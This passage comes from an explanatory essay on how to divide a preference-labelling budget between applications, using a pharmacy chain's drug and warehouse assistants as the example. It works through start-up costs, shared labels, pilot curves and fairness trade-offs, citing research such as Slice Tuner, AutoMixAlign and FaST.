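The split changes less than proportionally with stakes and prices. Making drug errors four times as important multiplies the drug assistant's labels, relative to the warehouse's, by only 2.5, because each additional label helps less than the one before. If pharmacists doubled their price, the chain should spend more on their labels but buy fewer of them. The value of b hardly affects the split here as long as both assistants share it. With b = 0.25, the drug assistant would get 83 percent of the money instead of 84.

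*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) derives the same rule for groups of people in a training set, assuming that every label costs the same. Under this rule, small groups should usually get a larger share of the labels than their share of the population. If four groups make up 68, 30, 1 and 1 percent of the population and b = 1, each of the smallest groups gets about 6 percent of the labels. Likewise, an application with few users can need a larger share of the labels than its share of traffic.

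Their formula also includes error that no amount of data would remove. This error doesn't affect the split, so a high error rate alone is not a reason to buy labels. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) similarly recommends collecting new kinds of information instead of more examples once a model is close to the limit set by noise in the data. If the drug assistant's mistakes come from not knowing what else a customer takes, asking the customer will help more than another thousand labels.

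When b differs between applications, the formula no longer works, and the best split depends on the size of the budget. The chain can still find that split by allocating the money $100 at a time, each time to the application where it would reduce weighted error the most. The same procedure can divide money between human and model labels within an application.

### When is an application not worth its own dataset?

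A bespoke dataset costs money before anyone collects the first training label, because someone has to write and test the instructions, find annotators and build a test set. At the prices above, a test set of 500 labels costs $500 for the warehouse assistant and $5,000 for the drug assistant.

Comparing the last dollar in each application can't show whether to pay a start-up cost, because the first few labels always look valuable. The developer has to compare whole plans. Suppose the chain will build the drug dataset in any case, and public data are already worth m labels to the warehouse assistant. With n labels of its own, that assistant's error is

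$$(m+n)^{-0.5}$$

The chain can either spend all $10,000 on the drug assistant or pay the warehouse start-up cost and divide the rest between the two. The table shows when the chain should skip the warehouse dataset.

| Start-up cost | Skip the dataset if public data are already worth more than |
|---|---|
| $0 | 1,840 labels |
| $500 | 900 labels |
| $2,000 | 375 labels |
| $5,000 | 96 labels |

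If a bespoke dataset for the warehouse has a start-up cost of $2,000, it isn't worth building once public data is as useful as 375 of the warehouse's own labels. A larger total budget would make the same dataset worthwhile, because the start-up cost would take a smaller share of the budget. With five candidate applications, there are 32 possible combinations of datasets to build, few enough to calculate the best split for each and compare them.

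### What if one label helps several applications?

Labels on clear, polite answers might improve both assistants. Suppose each $1 warehouse label also helps the drug assistant 5 percent as much as a drug label does. It saves 50 cents of pharmacists' time, so its effective price is 50 cents. The best plan becomes 2,551 warehouse labels and 745 drug labels, and the total weighted error falls by about 5 percent. If a warehouse label helped 10 percent as much as a drug label, it would pay for itself, and the chain could replace pharmacists' labels with warehouse labels until the benefit wore off.

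It matters less whether drug labels also help the warehouse application. If two $10 drug labels could replace one $1 warehouse label, each drug label would save only 50 cents, so its effective price would be $9.50.

Labels for one application can also harm another. In *AutoMixAlign*, Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on one preference dataset at a time. The table shows its percentage scores for following instructions (IFEval), programming (MBPP) and avoiding toxic text (Toxigen).

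| Preference data | Instructions | Programming | Avoiding toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 49.9 | 51.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (general chat) | 43.4 | 44.6 | 69.8 |
| CodeUltraFeedback (programming) | 35.9 | 52.2 | 76.3 |
| SafeRLHF (safety) | 29.0 | 48.6 | 100.0 |

The programming data also made the model much less toxic. But the chat data made it worse at programming, and the safety data made it worse at following instructions. A chain that trained one model for both assistants would have to account for these side effects when deciding which data to buy. Training two separate models would avoid the harm but lose the benefit of sharing.

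Before buying more labels for a neglected application, a developer can try giving its existing labels more weight. When Corrado and colleagues combined the chat and programming data in the ordinary way, the programming score fell to 37.8 percent, lower than with either dataset alone. Their own method first trains a specialist model θ_i on each dataset D_i, then trains a shared model θ to solve

$$\min_\theta\ \max_i\ \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{z\in D_i}\max\{L(\theta,z)-L(\theta_i,z),\,0\}$$

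L is the DPO loss on comparison z. Training concentrates on the task where the shared model is furthest behind that task's specialist, and stops using comparisons where the shared model has caught up. One version reached 51.4 percent on programming with the same two datasets. With all three datasets, it averaged 54.4 percent over five benchmarks, compared with 51.0 for ordinary training and 45.0 for drawing equally from each dataset.

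The method takes about twice as much training and needs no new labels. But it can't show which dataset to enlarge, because the shared model can easily match a specialist trained on too few labels.

### How can a developer plan without knowing the curves?

The chain doesn't know a or b when it starts, so it has to estimate them from a pilot. It could buy 200 labels for each assistant, for $2,200 in total, then train on 50, 100 and 200 of them and measure the error each time. The plan above includes more than 200 labels for each assistant, so all the pilot labels would be useful as training data.

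In *Slice Tuner*, Tae and Whang (2020) divide a budget among parts of a dataset, such as types of clothing in a set of images. They train models on random samples of different sizes, fit a power law to each part's results, and use these curves to calculate how much data to buy for each part, allowing for different prices. They buy the data in stages and refit the curves between stages, because early curves are unreliable and data for one part can change the model's error on another.

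One test started with 200 images of each of ten types of clothing and allocated 6,000 more. A single round of planning reduced the loss from 0.423 to 0.327, and repeated planning reduced it to between 0.300 and 0.304. The single round added 2,203 images of one type, while repeated planning added 1,239 to 1,495 of that type. In another test, on a mixture of clothing and handwritten digits, collecting equal amounts of everything required a budget 15 to 100 percent larger than planning did to reach the same loss.

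The method still helped when each type of clothing had only 30 images and the curves were very noisy. With 500 more images, it reached a loss of 0.475, compared with 0.508 when the new images were split equally among the types. The advantage was small on photographs of faces (0.547 against 0.554), and the results varied by almost as much from run to run. None of these tests involved preference data, whose noisier labels would make the curves harder to fit.

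Rolf and colleagues show that plans based on a pilot can be very unreliable. Their pilot used 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres. They fitted a curve for each genre and calculated how to divide a new collection to make predictions for the worse-predicted genre as accurate as possible. On average, these plans did this better than dividing the collection equally or in proportion to the genres' popularity. However, the plans varied widely between ten repetitions. The recommended share for one genre ranged from almost 0 to 4 percent for a new collection the same size as the pilot, and from almost 0 to 82 percent for one eight times as large.

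The chain should therefore not plan its whole budget from a small pilot. It could instead double the amount of data, refit the curves and plan again. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* recommends spending more in the early rounds, but its advice is for a single policy. With several applications, a large early purchase could go to the wrong one.

A rough split usually keeps the total weighted error close to its minimum, though. Suppose the pilot estimate of the drug assistant's *a* is twice the true value. The chain would then buy 896 drug labels and 1,040 warehouse labels, and the total weighted error would be only 1 percent higher than with the best split. If the estimate were half the true value, the increase would also be about 1 percent. Most of the change falls on the warehouse assistant, whose error rises by 22 percent in the first case.

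Experiments show the same pattern. In Rolf and colleagues' tests on five datasets, the overall error changed little across a wide range of splits, while the error for each group changed considerably. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) studies how to divide an annotation budget between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Many splits came within 2 to 10 percent of the best result. The range of such splits was wider for larger models, and splits that worked for small models also worked for large ones. If this also holds for splits between applications, the chain could run its pilots cheaply on a small model.

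### Should the chain protect the worst-served application?

Minimising total weighted error, which counts each mistake about drugs as four, can leave one application much less accurate than another. The chain might instead prefer to make its worst result as good as possible, but it would have to decide what counts as worst. The table compares four plans for spending the same $10,000.

| Plan | Drug labels | Warehouse labels | Weighted errors per 100 drug answers | Weighted errors per 100 warehouse answers | Sum |
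|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal money | 500 | 5,000 | 17.9 | 1.4 | 19.3 |
| Lowest total | 844 | 1,555 | 13.8 | 2.5 | 16.3 |
| Equal error rates | 909 | 909 | 13.3 | 3.3 | 16.6 |
| Equal weighted errors | 994 | 62 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 25.4 |

Giving both assistants the same error rate raises the total by less than 2 percent. Equalising the weighted errors raises it much more, because the chain would take nearly all the warehouse's labels, which would reduce drug errors by 8 percent but make the warehouse's errors five times as common. I would choose the plan with the lowest total here and, if drug errors are still too common, raise their weight or the budget. A strict worst-case rule makes more sense when every application must meet a minimum standard and good results in one can't make up for failure in another.

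A developer can also balance low overall loss against similar losses across parts of the data. Tae and Whang add a penalty for any part with above-average loss and let the user set its size. On the clothing images, raising the penalty from zero to its highest setting reduced the average difference between each type's loss and the overall loss from 0.160 to 0.112, but raised the overall loss from 0.284 to 0.317. On census data, where the parts already had more similar losses, the penalty made almost no difference.

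### How should labels be divided among people who disagree?

Ding and colleagues face the same choice between the total and the worst-served when they divide one budget of human labels among people with different tastes. Their routing method, described earlier, is called welfare-aware preference acquisition. Each person i has a score U_i, which is 1 minus the average squared error of that person's labels. The method picks the labels that maximise

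$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i+0.5)^{\rho}}{\rho}$$

The weight w_i is larger for people the application is mainly meant to serve. With equal weights and ρ = 1, the method maximises the average score. Lower values of ρ favour people whose preferences the labels represent badly. For example, at ρ = −5, the same improvement counts about 58 percent more for someone with a score of 0.77 than for someone with a score of 0.87. As a person's score rises, further improvements for them count less, and the money is spent on others instead.

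Ding and colleagues also prove that weights can be necessary, because maximising the average can leave one group far below its minimum standard even when the budget could meet every group's.

The researchers tested the method on Roleplay, six collections of synthetic preferences for fictional people from different parts of the world, and on OpinionQA, which contains survey answers from four regions. The table gives percentage scores for the African Roleplay collection after they replaced 20 percent of the labels. They chose the priority group at random from a tenth of the people.

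| Which labels to replace | Everyone | Worst-served tenth | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Their method, equal weights and ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| Their method, double weight for the priority group and ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Replacing a random 20 percent of the labels removes about 20 percent of the error. The method removed 47 percent with the same number of labels. In all four main collections, it beat random choice by 4.7 to 4.9 points on average and by 4.8 to 5.7 points for the worst-served tenth.

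Most of that gain came from finding labels that were likely to be wrong, since the method did just as well with equal weights and no special concern for the worst-served. With equal weights, lowering ρ from 1 to −5 helped the worst-served tenth by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. Doubling the priority group's weight at ρ = 1 had a larger effect. It raised the group's score by 9 to 10 points and gave it more than a third of the labels, although the group contained only a tenth of the people. Lowering ρ to −5 then returned some of those labels to everyone else.

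These priorities had little effect on the final models. In two of the collections, Ding and colleagues trained policies with four different settings, and none of the three scores varied by more than 0.13 points across the settings. In the same tests, the method beat random selection by at least 0.37 points. Better labels for one group don't guarantee much better answers for that group, so a developer who wants to help it may need to check the trained model.

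In a small human evaluation, 13 raters ranked four models' responses to 96 combinations of person and prompt. The model trained with the method's labels had an average rank of 2.30, compared with 2.75 for random selection and 2.31 for the model trained only on true labels. But the model trained only on true labels came first in 38 percent of rankings, compared with 27 percent for the method's model. The raters judged whether a response suited a described person, so the result doesn't show whether real users would be happier.

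The pharmacy chain could use the same objective with applications in place of people. The method assumes that all labels cost the same, so the chain would have to divide each label's benefit by its price.

### Can applications share most of their labelling work?

If several applications judge answers by similar qualities, the developer can identify those qualities once and then learn how much each one matters to each application. Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025), in *FaST*, do this for individual users. Everyone answers the same questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, choosing the best of several responses to each. The method then has three steps:

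1. GPT-4o reads the questionnaire, without anyone's answers, and proposes 20 features on which the responses differ, such as humour or level of detail.
2. A small language model scores every response on each feature from 1 to 5.
3. For each user, the method learns 20 weights that best explain that user's choices.

The reward model for user u is

$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_{f=1}^{20}\lambda_{u,f}\,\phi_f(x,y)$$

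where φ_f is the score on feature f and λ is the user's weight for it. Everything except the weights is the same for all users, so a new user adds only 20 numbers to learn.

The method was tested on two new datasets. In one, ten fantasy characters choose among three actions in each of 129 situations. In the other, eight types of user choose among four answers to each of 100 general questions. After learning from 64 choices per character, the method predicted 69.4 percent of new choices correctly, compared with 63.9 percent for a fully fine-tuned reward model and 33.3 percent for guessing. With 50 choices per user on the general questions, it scored 75.3 percent, compared with 72.0 percent for the fine-tuned model and 25 percent for guessing. Accuracy on those questions remained high with as few as 16 choices. Learning the weights for all eight users took about seven seconds on an ordinary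 processor.

The gain was smaller when the researchers used the reward model to train the policy. A judge model preferred the personalised responses to the original model's about 77 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent after ordinary DPO on the same choices. The eight types of user differed only in expertise, length and tone, which are easy to describe as features. GPT-4o wrote the responses and made all the users' choices, and real people may be less consistent.

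At $10 each, 50 choices by pharmacists would cost the chain $500, although picking the best of four answers takes longer than comparing two. This approach could work well for deciding how much caution, detail and warmth each assistant needs, but it would work badly for judging whether a dose is correct unless the small model that scores the features can detect a wrong dose.

Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, train one model on comparisons from many tasks so that it can adapt to a new task using a few comparisons in its input, without further training. They argue that a budget comparable to what one task normally needs can be spread across all the training tasks.

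For a developer, this replaces a separate cost for each application with one large cost at the start. Suppose an application needs 1,000 labels on its own but only 100 after shared training, and the shared training takes 5,000 labels. Sharing would then save labels from the sixth application onwards. (These numbers are assumptions.)

In the tests, models trained only on comparisons did about as well on new tasks as models trained on numerical rewards. But the tasks were choosing among a few options, finding a way through a simple environment and controlling simulated machines, and nobody has shown that the approach works for aligning language models. The method also assumes that new tasks resemble the training tasks, and an assistant for drug questions might have little in common with one for packing orders.

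### Has anyone divided a budget among real applications?

No published experiment appears to have divided one budget for preference labels among several real applications and measured the result in each. The closest evidence from language models concerns written answers rather than comparisons.

Arabelly, Nemade and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs*, divided a budget for written answers among the tasks in two public datasets. One had 1,691 tasks, including translation and summarisation, and the other had eight. Their method gives every task a minimum of about five examples and allocates the rest in proportion to

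$$\frac{1}{\text{average confidence on the task}}$$

Confidence is the probability the model gives to its own answer before training. If the chain's model had an average confidence of 0.2 on drug questions and 0.4 on warehouse questions, the drug assistant would get twice as many answers. The minimum prevents the hardest tasks from taking the whole budget, as they could under an earlier method that selected only the most uncertain tasks.

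This simple rule matched or beat more complicated ways of choosing examples, and it cut annotation costs by up to 80 percent. Training on the selected examples also gave a 4 percent higher score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, than training on the complete dataset. The answers already existed, so the researchers hid them and revealed only the ones the method selected.

The rule leaves out the stakes and the price of a label, which account for the whole difference between the chain's two assistants in the example above. Low confidence also doesn't mean that more labels will help, because confidence has the same problems with long and open-ended answers as the entropy measure in Active Preference Learning. And a model can have high confidence in a wrong answer about a drug interaction. The chain could use confidence to decide where to run its first pilots, but it would still need the pilots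 to find out where labels reduce errors.
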